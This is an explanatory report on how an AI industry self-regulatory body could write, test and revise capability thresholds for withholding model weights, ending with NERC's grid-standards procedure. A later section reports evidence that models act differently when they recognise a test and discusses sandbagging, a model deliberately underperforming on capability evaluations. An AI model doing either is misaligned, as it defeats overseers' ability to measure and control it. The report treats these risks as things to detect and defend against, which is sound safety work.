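# How an AI industry body would write and revise capability thresholds for withholding model weights

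## What the body would decide, and why the procedure matters

The developer of a large AI model can publish it for anyone to download, or keep it on its own servers and sell access. So far, each developer has mostly made that choice alone. In 2026, several people in industry and government proposed an industry body that would set common safety rules for the most capable models. Such a body could bar its members from releasing a model for download once the model reaches a stated level of dangerous ability. It would then need a procedure for writing that level down, approving it, and changing it when it turns out to be wrong. Bodies in electricity, finance and technical standards have done comparable work for decades, with procedures that differ greatly in speed and in who votes.

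### Open weights

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights, or parameters. Training adjusts billions of these numbers in small steps, first until the model predicts text well and then until it does the tasks its developer wants. Nearly everything the model has learned is in the weights. The software that runs them is comparatively short and widely available, so anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model.

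Open weights are trained model parameters published for anyone to download, run and modify. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba have all released models this way. A hospital can run an open model on its own machines without sending patient records to a vendor. Academic researchers can study its internal workings, and a small company can adapt it without worrying that the supplier will raise the price or withdraw the product. A ban on publication removes these benefits, and if the threshold is set too low, it does so without improving safety.

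Developers lose control of a model when they publish its weights. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of misuse, for cyberattacks or biological weapons, depends largely on the protections developers build in and the testing behind them. This fairly describes a hosted model, where the developer can filter requests, watch for suspicious accounts and patch a flaw for every user overnight. It fits a published model much less well, because the filters and account monitoring stay on the developer's servers. The published model is still trained to refuse dangerous requests, but a downloader can train that behavior away at a tiny fraction of the original cost.

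A developer can release withheld weights later, but it cannot recall weights it has published. Within hours of a popular release, there are copies on other websites, on private disks and in other countries, and taking down the original page does not remove them. A licence can forbid harmful uses, but it restrains only people who respect licences. The model may also grow more capable after release, because other people continue to train it and connect it to new tools. A test done before publication therefore has to account for what the model could do a year later, after strangers have modified it, which is difficult.

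### Capability, compute and safeguards

A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which a rule begins to apply, in this case the rule that a developer withhold the model's weights. A threshold might say that "the model can guide a person with basic laboratory training through making a known pathogen, where that person would have failed without it." This describes what people can do with the model, which can't be determined by inspecting the weights, so someone has to choose a test and decide which result meets the threshold.

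Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, describes a hypothetical case in which a developer's model scores above a set level on a benchmark (a standard collection of test tasks) for biological risk. Under the industry body's rules, the developer must then run more safety tests before deployment, and poor results lead to more mitigation or a blocked release. If the developer deploys anyway, the body can suspend the model and fine the company. Suspension works for a hosted model but not for weights that have already been published. A rule on weights therefore has to take effect before release, because a fine afterwards can only deter future violations.

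A compute threshold, by contrast, limits the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the European Union's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" above 10^25. Compute thresholds are attractive because a developer can estimate the number before training starts, and it doesn't depend on how hard anyone tried to get a good score.

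But better training methods produce the same capabilities with less compute. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took no more than 10^26 operations to train. A rule that applied only above that number would have missed them. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concluded that this is bad news for international agreements that rely on verifying compute. It seems to follow that a rule about publication can use compute as a simple first screen for which models need testing, if the threshold is low enough, but not to determine which ones are dangerous.

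Some measures fall in between. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's own figures. He thinks loss is an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. Loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code, among other things. This matters a good deal for dangerous abilities, because two models with the same loss could differ greatly in how useful they are to an attacker.

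Finally, a safeguard requirement specifies what a developer must do once a model crosses a threshold, typically running filters, monitoring users, and protecting the weights from theft. Company safety policies tend to pair each threshold with a set of safeguards, so the two are easy to confuse. With a hosted model, there is some room for error, since a threshold set slightly too low only means that the developer runs some unnecessary filters. There is almost no room for error with open weights, because few safeguards still work after someone downloads the model. The only dependable safeguard is to withhold the weights, so the threshold determines whether they can be released at all.

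### Why one developer's restraint is not enough

Suppose twelve developers can each build a model with some dangerous ability, and each one, judging alone, would withhold the weights with probability *p*. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all twelve withhold is *p*^12. At *p* = 0.9 that is about 28 percent. Even at *p* = 0.99 there is roughly one chance in nine that somebody publishes, and one publication is enough to make the ability available to others. When any member of a group can act for everyone, the least cautious member effectively decides, which philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. Assuming independence overstates the risk, since developers read each other's safety reports and use similar tests, which makes their decisions more likely to agree. But unless their decisions always match, a release is still more likely with twelve developers than with one.

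Commercial pressure can also lower *p*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warns that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom that makes AI's risks worse. Thomas cites Anthropic itself as an example. The company dropped a safety guarantee for new models and explained that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". Thomas adds that OpenAI responded to the same pressure by spending less time on safety testing before release.

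Thomas's examples are about testing and speed, though, so they apply only partly to weights. A company that sells access to its models already has a commercial reason to keep the weights closed. The pressure to publish falls mainly on challengers, who can win users from the leaders by giving away what the leaders sell. A common rule against publication would therefore take away some members' main way of competing and hardly affect others, and members would probably vote accordingly.

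A common rule also binds only the body's members. If a company outside the body, perhaps in another country, publishes a model with the same ability, the members' restraint will only have delayed the ability's spread. The delay may still be useful, since it gives defenders time to fix software flaws or laboratories time to tighten their screening of DNA orders, but it's a smaller benefit than keeping the ability out of circulation permanently.

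### Self-regulatory organizations and their supervisors

A self-regulatory organization (SRO) is a private body, run wholly or partly by an industry, that writes and enforces rules for that industry's members. Most of the AI proposals are modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the SRO for US brokers. A government agency, called the supervisor, approves, returns or changes an SRO's rules. FINRA's supervisor is the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Similarly, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes binding standards for the electricity grid under a federal agency.

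A voluntary club may have the same member companies as a self-regulatory organization (SRO), and even the same text, but it has no power to hold them to it. A brokerage firm must belong to FINRA to trade securities, so it would have to close if it left, while a developer that leaves a club loses only a seat at meetings. The AI industry already has a club, the Frontier Model Forum, which coordinates risk management among its members. Thomas counts every major frontier developer except xAI as a member, and lists what the Forum would need to become a supervised SRO: statutory authority, compulsory membership and government oversight.

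The White House pledge of September 2026 is looser still. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a four-point "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" built around independent audits and internal controls. The headline of Duball's article, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, suggests that the pledge is not legally binding. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, sees it as a path toward a self-regulatory standard and in many ways a positive step, but notes that it leaves other questions of frontier AI governance unanswered.

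Stock exchanges are also supervised SROs, and one has proposed a rule on AI. The Long-Term Stock Exchange wants to require yearly independent examination of companies' AI risk policies and safeguards, with public reporting, according to Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026). The rule concerns disclosure and doesn't cover model weights, but it shows the supervised route in use, since the exchange wrote the text and then had to submit it to the SEC.

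Statutory backing would also reduce antitrust risk. Competitors who agree to keep a product off the market invite antitrust scrutiny, and an agreement not to publish weights above a set capability level is of that kind. Thomas argues that FINRA can coordinate the conduct of rival firms without antitrust liability because Congress wrote the structure of self-regulatory organizations into law.

Commentators disagree about how much a supervisor can add. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier argues, in an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny*, 2026), that existing government systems are not suited to detecting the risks of highly capable models or judging whether the developers' mitigations are adequate. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, concludes from the history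 of finance that self-regulatory organizations can play a narrow role but can't replace public oversight. If both are right, the body would need oversight from an agency that may be unable to evaluate its tests. Such an agency would find it hard to reject a test on the merits, and its approval might amount to little more than a check that the body followed its own procedure.

### Too early, too late, and written by insiders

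A common rule is designed to make all members use the same threshold, so if that threshold is in the wrong place, every member gets it wrong at once.

An industry body could go wrong by fixing a threshold before anyone knows what to measure. Roberts and Ziosi (2025), in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, find significant ambiguity about what should be standardised for advanced AI, when, and by whom. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, write that there is no settled science of frontier assessment. Benchmarks saturate, meaning that the best models all score near the top and the test no longer separates them. Results carry uncertainty that nobody reports, and a certificate issued on one day is weak evidence about a system that changes afterwards. If a body had set its biological threshold as a score on a virology quiz, the quiz might have been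 a reasonable proxy while models knew little virology. Once every new model passed it, the rule would forbid publishing any new model's weights or, more likely, members would stop taking it seriously.

Waiting for better science has its own risk. If a developer publishes the weights of a model above the eventual threshold while the drafters are still at work, the rule will come too late to withhold that level of capability and can only govern the next level up. Waiting also may not bring the clarity that would justify it. In November, the evaluation group METR reported that the abilities relevant to AI research were rising fast and getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

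The body has good reason to start with a strict threshold and relax it as evidence comes in, because publication is final and withholding isn't. But this approach assumes that the rule will be easy to relax. Members that sell access to closed models would gain from a strict rule that keeps free competitors off the market, so they might not want to loosen it. Whether starting strict is prudent or merely convenient for incumbents depends on how revision works and who can force it.

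Writing the thresholds requires people who can test frontier models in a scientifically valid way. Nguyen and colleagues, two of whom were senior AI officials in US government agencies, call such people the scarcest resource and say that this expertise has increasingly moved into private companies. Outside evaluators generally get access to a model at the developer's discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement, and for one release at a time. Cofone (2026) observes in *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* that providers, rather than regulators, increasingly set the standards used to measure their own systems.

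Thomas would accept the dependence and manage it by having developers lend research and safety staff to the committees that write audit rules, with independent directors on the board and an agency that has the last word. Nguyen and colleagues would let companies pay for and help build shared testing tools, but would not let any AI company fund the work of defining "safe". They point to the credit-rating agencies before 2008, which were paid by the issuers they rated. Both proposals leave room for developers' engineers to help with the tests, but they differ on whether people with a stake in the answer should also help choose how much danger is too much. That choice is only partly technical, and a procedure can separate it from building the tests.

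As of early December 2026, there was no public report that an industry body of this kind had begun work. Nguyen and colleagues recount that in July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a FINRA-style body and that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, but a draft executive order later stalled. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the three companies then planned a body without government oversight, which they hoped to launch by early 2027. In October, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reported that the director of national intelligence may permit an industry self-regulatory organization.

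Whichever body comes first, its procedure for a threshold on weights will have five parts:

1. the test that triggers the rule, including who runs it and how hard they try to bring out the model's full ability;
2. drafting and balloting, from the first proposal to the vote that adopts a text;
3. revision, and in particular whether tests and cut-off scores can change faster than the rule they serve;
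4. government approval, if there is a supervisor, and what happens when it objects;
5. voting rights, which decide whether developers can outvote everyone else, or one group of developers another.

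## How a test result becomes a trigger for withholding weights

An evaluation-based trigger is a specified test result that counts as reaching a capability threshold. To write one, drafters start with a harm they want to prevent, name the ability it requires, pick a test that stands in for that ability, and choose a cut-off score. Then they specify how hard the testers must try, leave a margin for what the testers will miss, and state what the developer must do when a model reaches the threshold. If an early step is wrong, making the later steps more precise won't correct it.

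### From a harm to a cut-off score

Suppose the body wants a trigger for cyberattacks (the numbers in this example are invented). The drafters begin with a harm scenario in which a criminal gang with no skilled hackers downloads a model and uses it to shut down a regional hospital network. The scenario has to be this specific because it defines who the attacker is and what help they already have. Intelligence services have their own experts and would gain much less from the same model, so a rule about them would need a harder test.

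The gang lacks a person who can get from a first foothold to control of a whole network. The drafters therefore define the capability as taking over a moderately defended company network without help from a skilled human. They leave out what the gang can already do, such as collecting a ransom.

Nobody can test this on real hospitals, so the drafters choose 50 simulated company networks in an isolated environment. Testers record how many the model takes over within a fixed budget of time and computing power. Substituting simulated networks for real ones is probably the least reliable step in the process. They may be easier to take over because nobody is defending them, or harder because their builders left out the careless mistakes that real staff make. A written quiz would be easier to run but a worse substitute, since a model can know a lot about intrusions and still fail to carry one out.

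The drafters then need a cut-off, but they can't interpret a score of 50 percent without a comparison. They could get one by giving the same networks to professional security testers, whom a gang can't easily hire. If the testers take over half the networks in a week, a model that does as well can replace the expert the gang lacks, and 50 percent becomes a sensible cut-off.

The comparison with professionals still doesn't settle how much danger is acceptable. The UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in the country's framework for AI safety, starting with missing definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds. The committee concludes that decisions about the risks society should accept must ultimately rest with a government accountable to Parliament. On that view, an industry body could choose the 50 networks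 but could not set the 50 percent threshold itself.

The next step is elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability in a test through methods such as prompting, tools and further training. In the example, the model takes over 12 networks (24 percent) when the testers only give it instructions, but 20 (40 percent) with the same weights when they also supply good software tools, let it plan at length and allow several attempts. If the standard fixed the test and the cut-off but not the elicitation, the developer could choose which of these scores to report.

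The number of attempts matters because a person running downloaded weights can try as often as their hardware allows, and no provider will notice the failures. If a model succeeds at a task one time in ten and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in twenty tries is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88 percent. In some attacks the victim will notice the failures, which limits the advantage of repeated attempts, but much of the preparation happens on the attacker's own machines.

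A safety margin is the distance between the score at which drafters think the danger begins and the score at which the rule applies. It allows for abilities that the testers failed to bring out and for improvements after the test. With a margin of five points, the rule in the example would apply at 45 percent. That margin is small, given that better elicitation has just added sixteen points.

Developers have found it hard to justify the size of a margin. An early version of Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, included a "6x scaling buffer", a margin expressed as growth in model scale. In the policy's change log, Anthropic (2026) records that its evaluations in one domain were not explicitly designed to establish this buffer. The company could not confidently predict a buffer with its techniques, so it relied on empirical observations and rough predictions.

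Finally, the drafters specify what happens when a score reaches the threshold. Under a strict trigger, the developer must withhold the weights, whatever else it believes about the model. Under a looser rule, the developer or a committee decides, weighing the score with other considerations. The drafters also have to say whether the developer may give the weights to vetted researchers, and whether it may retrain the model to remove the ability and test it again.

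### Point estimates and upper bounds

The model's 40 percent is only an estimate, because another 50 networks of the same kind would have produced a somewhat different score. Statisticians express this uncertainty as a 95 percent confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value about 95 times in 100. One common method, the Wilson interval, uses the observed share *p*, the number of tasks *n* and a constant *z* of 1.96:

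(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 20 successes in 50, this gives a range from 28 to 54 percent. A rule with a cut-off of 50 percent would let the developer publish the weights if it used the point estimate of 40 percent, but would require the developer to withhold them if it used the upper bound of 54 percent.

If the testers instead use 200 networks and the model takes over 80 of them, the score is still 40 percent, but the range narrows to between 33 and 47 percent. This changes the verdict under the upper-bound rule.

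| The rule applies when | 20 of 50 networks | 80 of 200 networks |
|---|---|---|
| the point estimate reaches 50% | publish (40%) | publish (40%) |
| the upper bound reaches 50% | withhold (54%) | publish (47%) |
| the upper bound reaches 45% (five-point margin) | withhold (54%) | withhold (47%) |

With the margin included, the developer would need about 400 networks at the same success rate to bring the upper bound below 45 percent.

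The point-estimate rule more often lets a developer publish a model it ought to withhold, while the upper-bound rule more often makes it withhold a model that is below the threshold. A model whose true rate is exactly 50 percent ought to be withheld. In a test on 50 networks, it will score below 50 percent about 44 percent of the time by luck alone, and the point-estimate rule would then let the developer publish it. The upper-bound rule would let the developer publish only if the model took over 18 networks or fewer, which happens about 3 percent of the time. But under that rule, the developer of a model with a true rate of 40 percent would have to withhold it after about two in three tests on 50 networks, or about one in six tests on 200 networks.

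An upper-bound rule therefore gives developers a reason to pay for larger tests. Under a point-estimate rule, a developer near the threshold might prefer a small, noisy test that it could pass by luck. Since nobody can undo the publication of weights, the upper bound seems the better rule for them, as long as every test run counts. Otherwise a developer could repeat the test until it passed.

The interval accounts only for chance in which networks the testers used. It also assumes the results are independent, but networks built by one team are likely to share software and weaknesses, so the actual uncertainty is larger. It doesn't measure how well the simulated networks represent real ones.

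OpenAI has already acted on something like an upper bound, though not a numerical one. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that early test results for an upcoming model, Astra, were strong enough that the company could not rule out "Critical" cyber ability, the highest level in its safety framework. OpenAI tightened security and paused any internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet the stricter controls.

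"Cannot rule out" would be harder to use as a common rule, because two companies with the same evidence might disagree about what it rules out. A false alarm is also more serious with open weights, because the developer has to give up the release rather than add security.

### Testing what strangers could make of the model

*Guardrails for growth* also lists insufficient safeguards for irreversible release as a separate gap from the lack of powers to restrict or halt deployment. The distinction makes sense because an order to halt deployment comes too late once weights are published. The committee describes open-weight models as easy to adopt and difficult to control once released. A trigger for withholding weights therefore has to be based on tests of the most dangerous model that someone could plausibly make from the published file, rather than the model as the developer would ship it,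 with its refusals in place.

OpenAI tried to test for this before it released its gpt-oss models (about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters) in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, called malicious fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of tasks. The researchers acted as attackers and trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in two dangerous fields.

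For biology, they collected tasks related to creating threats and trained the model on them by reinforcement learning, with access to a web browser. For cybersecurity, they had it write and run code to solve capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. They then tested the fine-tuned versions for severe risks, alongside other open models and closed ones.

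The fine-tuned gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already placed below its "High" level in both fields. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work. The group concluded that the larger model did not reach High in either field, even after robust fine-tuning with what OpenAI calls its "field-leading training stack". OpenAI kept the fine-tuned versions private and published the original weights.

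The argument for release is that if skilled researchers with some of the best training tools in the industry can't bring the model up to the threshold, a gang or a lone extremist probably can't either. Their failure is much better evidence than a test of the shipped model. But part of the argument rests on the comparison with o3, which is only as sound as OpenAI's earlier verdict on o3. The argument also applies only to attackers as they were in August 2025. Training methods have improved since, and anyone with a copy of gpt-oss can apply the newer ones to it.

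Wallace and colleagues write that their findings "contributed to" OpenAI's decision to release the model, so the result was not a strict trigger. The same company built the model, trained the dangerous version, judged the results and decided whether to publish. An industry body that required this kind of testing would have to separate some of those roles.

The body would also have to decide who can do the fine-tuning. A smaller developer of open models may not have a training stack nearly as good as OpenAI's. If each developer fine-tuned its own models, the developers worst at fine-tuning would get the lowest scores and publish most easily, defeating the rule's purpose. The body could instead do the fine-tuning itself or pay a common team to do it, with a fixed budget for every model. That team would be deliberately producing dangerous models, so it would need security at least as good as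 the developers'.

### Comparing a model with what is already public

The model card also reports that OpenAI ran its biology evaluations on other companies' open models. On most of the evaluations, at least one of those models already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss-120b. Wallace and colleagues conclude that releasing gpt-oss might marginally increase the biological capabilities available in open models but would not substantially advance the frontier. This is a judgment of marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what people can already do with available models and tools.

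The case for using marginal risk is strong when a close equivalent of the model is already on thousands of computers. Withholding the model would protect hardly anyone, and researchers and small companies would lose access to it. It would also be hard to get members to accept a rule that stopped them from publishing a model much like one an outsider had published the month before.

If a rule compares each new model only with the best public one, small increases can add up to a large one without anyone breaking the rule. Suppose the rule lets each new model score up to five points higher than the best public one. After ten releases, the public frontier could rise by 50 points, from well below the danger level to well above it, and each developer could truthfully say that its model added little. A single release by a company outside the body would also raise the baseline for every member.

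This could happen quickly. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, that the leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber ability. Most of the capable open models are Chinese. If that gap held and Chinese developers stayed outside the industry body, a purely marginal rule might keep a new closed-model ability out of open release for about half a year.

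Small differences are also hard to measure. Suppose the best public model takes over 17 of the 50 simulated networks and the new one takes over 20. The difference is six points, but if the results are independent, its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −13 to +25 points, so the new model could be worse than the public one or far better. Testing both on the same networks would narrow the range somewhat, but a marginal rule would still need many more tasks than a rule with a fixed cut-off.

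The body could combine the two approaches by counting marginal risk below a fixed ceiling and ignoring it above. A developer could then publish a model that added little to what was already public, unless the model's own upper bound reached the ceiling. This would stop the steady upward drift. Members may still object to withholding a model when everyone can already download one like it. The only honest answer may be that a second such model from a well-known company would spread the ability further, because it would be better documented and easier to use.

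### How companies word their thresholds

An industry body could borrow from plenty of existing text. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research group, Anthropic published the first company framework of this kind in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones. Most of this text covers the early steps of the chain, where drafters describe a harm or a capability. Very little of it would lead two independent testers with the same results to the same verdict.

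OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines the company's two capability levels in general terms. High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical capability could open unprecedented new ones. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines them more specifically for each field. For biology, a model reaches High if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats, as quoted in the blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background and compares the model's help with the tools available in 2021.

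Fixing the baseline in 2021 makes the threshold more precise, which doesn't then move when someone releases a better open model, as it would under a marginal rule. The word "meaningful" is much less clear. If the model raised the share of novices who succeeded by ten percentage points, one tester might call the help meaningful and another might not.

A tester could observe more of what defines OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity. A model can reach it by producing working zero-day exploits, at every level of severity, against "many hardened real-world critical systems" with no human help. A zero-day exploit uses a software flaw that the maker doesn't yet know about. Two testers could agree on whether an exploit works but easily disagree on how many systems are "many" and what makes one "hardened". Those disagreements would matter most for a model near the threshold.

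Anthropic's threshold for AI research is the closest to being numerical. It applies when AI could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers still interpreted this in two ways, and in April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it meant doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve, not doubling researchers' productivity.

The two readings can lead to opposite conclusions. In a simple model where progress is proportional to the square root of research work times the square root of computing power, doubling research work alone speeds up progress by a factor of √2, or about 1.4. A tester who measured productivity would then find that the threshold had been reached, while one who measured progress would not.

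Google DeepMind and Meta define their thresholds more in terms of harm. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind set a cyber level that a model reaches if it helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale. To apply this, a tester has to estimate what the model can do, how many people would attempt such attacks, and how much damage they would do. Two testers who agree on every score could therefore disagree on the expected harm.

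Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 tied its levels directly to release. Meta would not release a model that gave significant help toward a catastrophic scenario unless the company could reduce the risk. It would stop developing a model that would uniquely enable such a scenario. The word "uniquely" makes the test a marginal one, because a model doesn't meet it if another public model can do the same. Meta's wording is the closest of the four to a rule about weights, though it too leaves the company to decide what counts as "significant".

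None of these thresholds is precise enough on its own for a body whose members compete. Within one company, the same few people interpret a vague word each time, so they can at least be consistent. Twelve companies would each interpret it differently, and those that wanted to publish weights would have a reason to read it narrowly.

A more precise version for the worked example might require a developer to withhold the weights if, after fine-tuning by a common team, the upper bound of the model's success rate on the current set of networks reaches 45 percent. Two testers would nearly always agree on whether a model met this condition, but developers could train their models to do badly on those networks. To protect against this, the body could keep the description of the harm in the main rule, so that it still applies when the score is misleading. It could put the score in a technical annex,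 the part of a standard that holds tests and cut-offs and can be changed more quickly.

### Triggers that rest on a forecast

In November 2026 Anthropic applied a threshold before any of its models had been shown to reach it. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a securities filing of November 10 in which the company said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. The company based this determination on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed in current models. The safety report for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, gave Anthropic's view that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because the safety report is about one model and the filing is about the company's future progress.

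A forecast like this suits a threshold for the pace of research, where measurements arrive late and a company may need months to prepare. It is harder to apply to weights, because a rule against publication has to cover a particular model, and Anthropic's forecast concerned the company's overall progress without identifying any one model as dangerous. If the body copied Anthropic's approach, members could disagree about whether a forecast for next year's models should stop someone from publishing a much weaker one today.

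A forecast about one model would be more useful. Suppose the body tracked earlier open models and found that outsiders typically raised their scores by 4 to 12 points in the first year after release. For a model with an upper bound of 47 percent today, it could forecast an upper bound between 51 and 59 percent after a year and require the developer to withhold the weights. This would give the body a safety margin based on evidence, which it could revise as it gathered more cases.

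Members could use forecasts against each other. A company that forecasts danger from its own future models accepts extra obligations, which makes the forecast fairly credible, but closed developers who forecast that a challenger's open model will become dangerous stand to gain from being believed. The body could require forecasters to publish a predicted score and a date, and let the restriction lapse if later testing doesn't confirm the forecast. A mistaken forecast would delay the developer's release and lose it customers, but the developer could still publish the weights later.

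### When the test stops working

A low score on a saturated test is still informative, since a model that fails an easy test is unlikely to have a dangerous ability, but testers learn little from a high score. Drafters can postpone saturation by using tasks without a natural ceiling, or by measuring how much faster people complete a task with the model than without it. Trials with people measure something closer to the actual harm, but they are slow and expensive.

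Anthropic has had a similar problem with its threshold for AI research. In February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold as it then stood, but added that confidently ruling out a crossing was becoming difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It had already committed to publishing a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so that it would not have to rely on those assessments alone.

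The body could adopt the same idea for weights and require extra evidence once the usual test can no longer rule out the danger. It could also treat a saturated test as a reason to withhold weights until a harder test is ready. Developers of open models would reasonably object that this penalized them for the body's failure to update its tests. A deadline for the new test would partly address that objection.

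Under-elicitation produces scores that are too low. Anthropic's review of its first year under the policy found that some of its evaluations lacked basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model reasons step by step before answering, and best-of-N, in which it makes several attempts and testers keep the best. Anthropic thought the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low, but it began tracking such gaps systematically. It also said it completed one round of evaluations three days late because its teams were improving their elicitation. An industry body that set tight testing deadlines could easily get worse tests.

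Anthropic had little to gain from a low score on a model it already planned to host. A developer that wants to publish the weights benefits directly from a low score, and an outsider can't easily tell whether the model is weak or the testers made too little effort. The standard can list minimum testing techniques, but the list will go out of date. A more durable rule would let any accredited tester submit a higher score, with evidence, during a fixed period before publication, and would use the highest valid score. The developer would then have a reason to find the best techniques before another tester did.

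Models also increasingly recognize when someone is testing them. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's investigations found Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 to be the most aware of their situation among its recent models. Noticing a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does, so measuring how much awareness changes behavior is more useful for a trigger than measuring awareness alone.

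Anthropic examined the internal workings of Mythos 5.2 during automated audits of its behavior. In 43 percent of the transcripts, it found signs that the model's awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5. Cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the model's behavior had changed or in which direction.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tried a more direct comparison on a related model. In one artificial environment with an obvious opportunity to cheat, Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34 percent of runs. After peralice added a single line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior, this fell to 7 percent. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which went from 57 to 53 percent. The result comes from a couple of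 days' work on one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

All of this evidence is about how models behave. A model that cheats less when it knows about a test hasn't necessarily hidden any ability. The danger for a capability trigger is sandbagging, where a model intentionally underperforms. A model that sandbagged on the simulated networks could score 20 percent in the test and far more after release, and larger samples would only make the testers more confident in the wrong number. OpenAI lists sandbagging among the risks for which it is still developing threat models and evaluations.

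Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) proposes giving outside testers the same access as employees throughout development. Apollo tests models for deceptive behavior and was taking steps to become an embedded evaluator itself. It argues that tests on the final version come too late for some dangers, because a model can cause harm inside the company before release. This argument is weaker for decisions about releasing weights, because people will download the final version. But earlier access would let testers compare the final model with previous versions and investigate an unexpected drop in its score.

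Malicious fine-tuning may be the most practical defense against sandbagging. Rewarding a model for succeeding at a dangerous task tends to remove whatever made it underperform, unless the model can also resist the training. Attackers with the weights could do the same, so the body would need this test anyway. The body could also use peralice's method and run part of the test twice, including a line identifying it as a test in only one of the runs. A large gap between the two scores would be grounds for withholding the weights until the testers could explain it.

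## How the North American grid body writes a binding standard

NERC, which writes the standards for the electricity grid, is probably the existing industry body whose work is most like what an AI body would have to do. Engineers from grid companies draft technical rules, the companies and other interested parties vote on them, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) makes them binding. FERC certified NERC for this role in 2006 and approved its first mandatory standards in 2007. NERC has been trying to speed up its procedure since 2022, and it has measured how much time its first attempt saved.

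### From a request to a filing

Anyone can ask for a new standard by submitting a Standard Authorization Request, which describes the risk and sets the scope of the project. A Standards Committee elected by the industry can accept the request, send it back for more work, reject it or delay it. According to NERC's *Request for Feedback* (2025), an accepted request goes out for 30 days of public comment. The drafting team must answer every comment in writing if the comment period is formal, but only has to read the comments if it is informal.

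The committee also appoints the drafting team, mostly industry volunteers. The team first revises the request, sometimes more than once, and needs the committee's permission before it starts writing the standard. It then drafts the requirements, a plan for phasing them in, and ratings that help determine the penalty for a violation.

NERC posts the draft standard for 45 days of comment. During the first 30 days, registered voters can join the ballot pool for that standard, and the pool's members vote in the last 10 days. The draft passes if at least 75 percent of the pool responds and two-thirds of the weighted vote is in favor. If it fails, the team usually revises it and holds another comment period and ballot, repeating this until the draft passes or the committee ends the project.

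Once a draft has passed and the team plans no more substantive changes, NERC holds a 10-day final ballot, in which earlier votes stand unless voters change them. If the board of trustees then adopts the standard, NERC files it with FERC. The standard isn't binding in the United States until FERC approves it.

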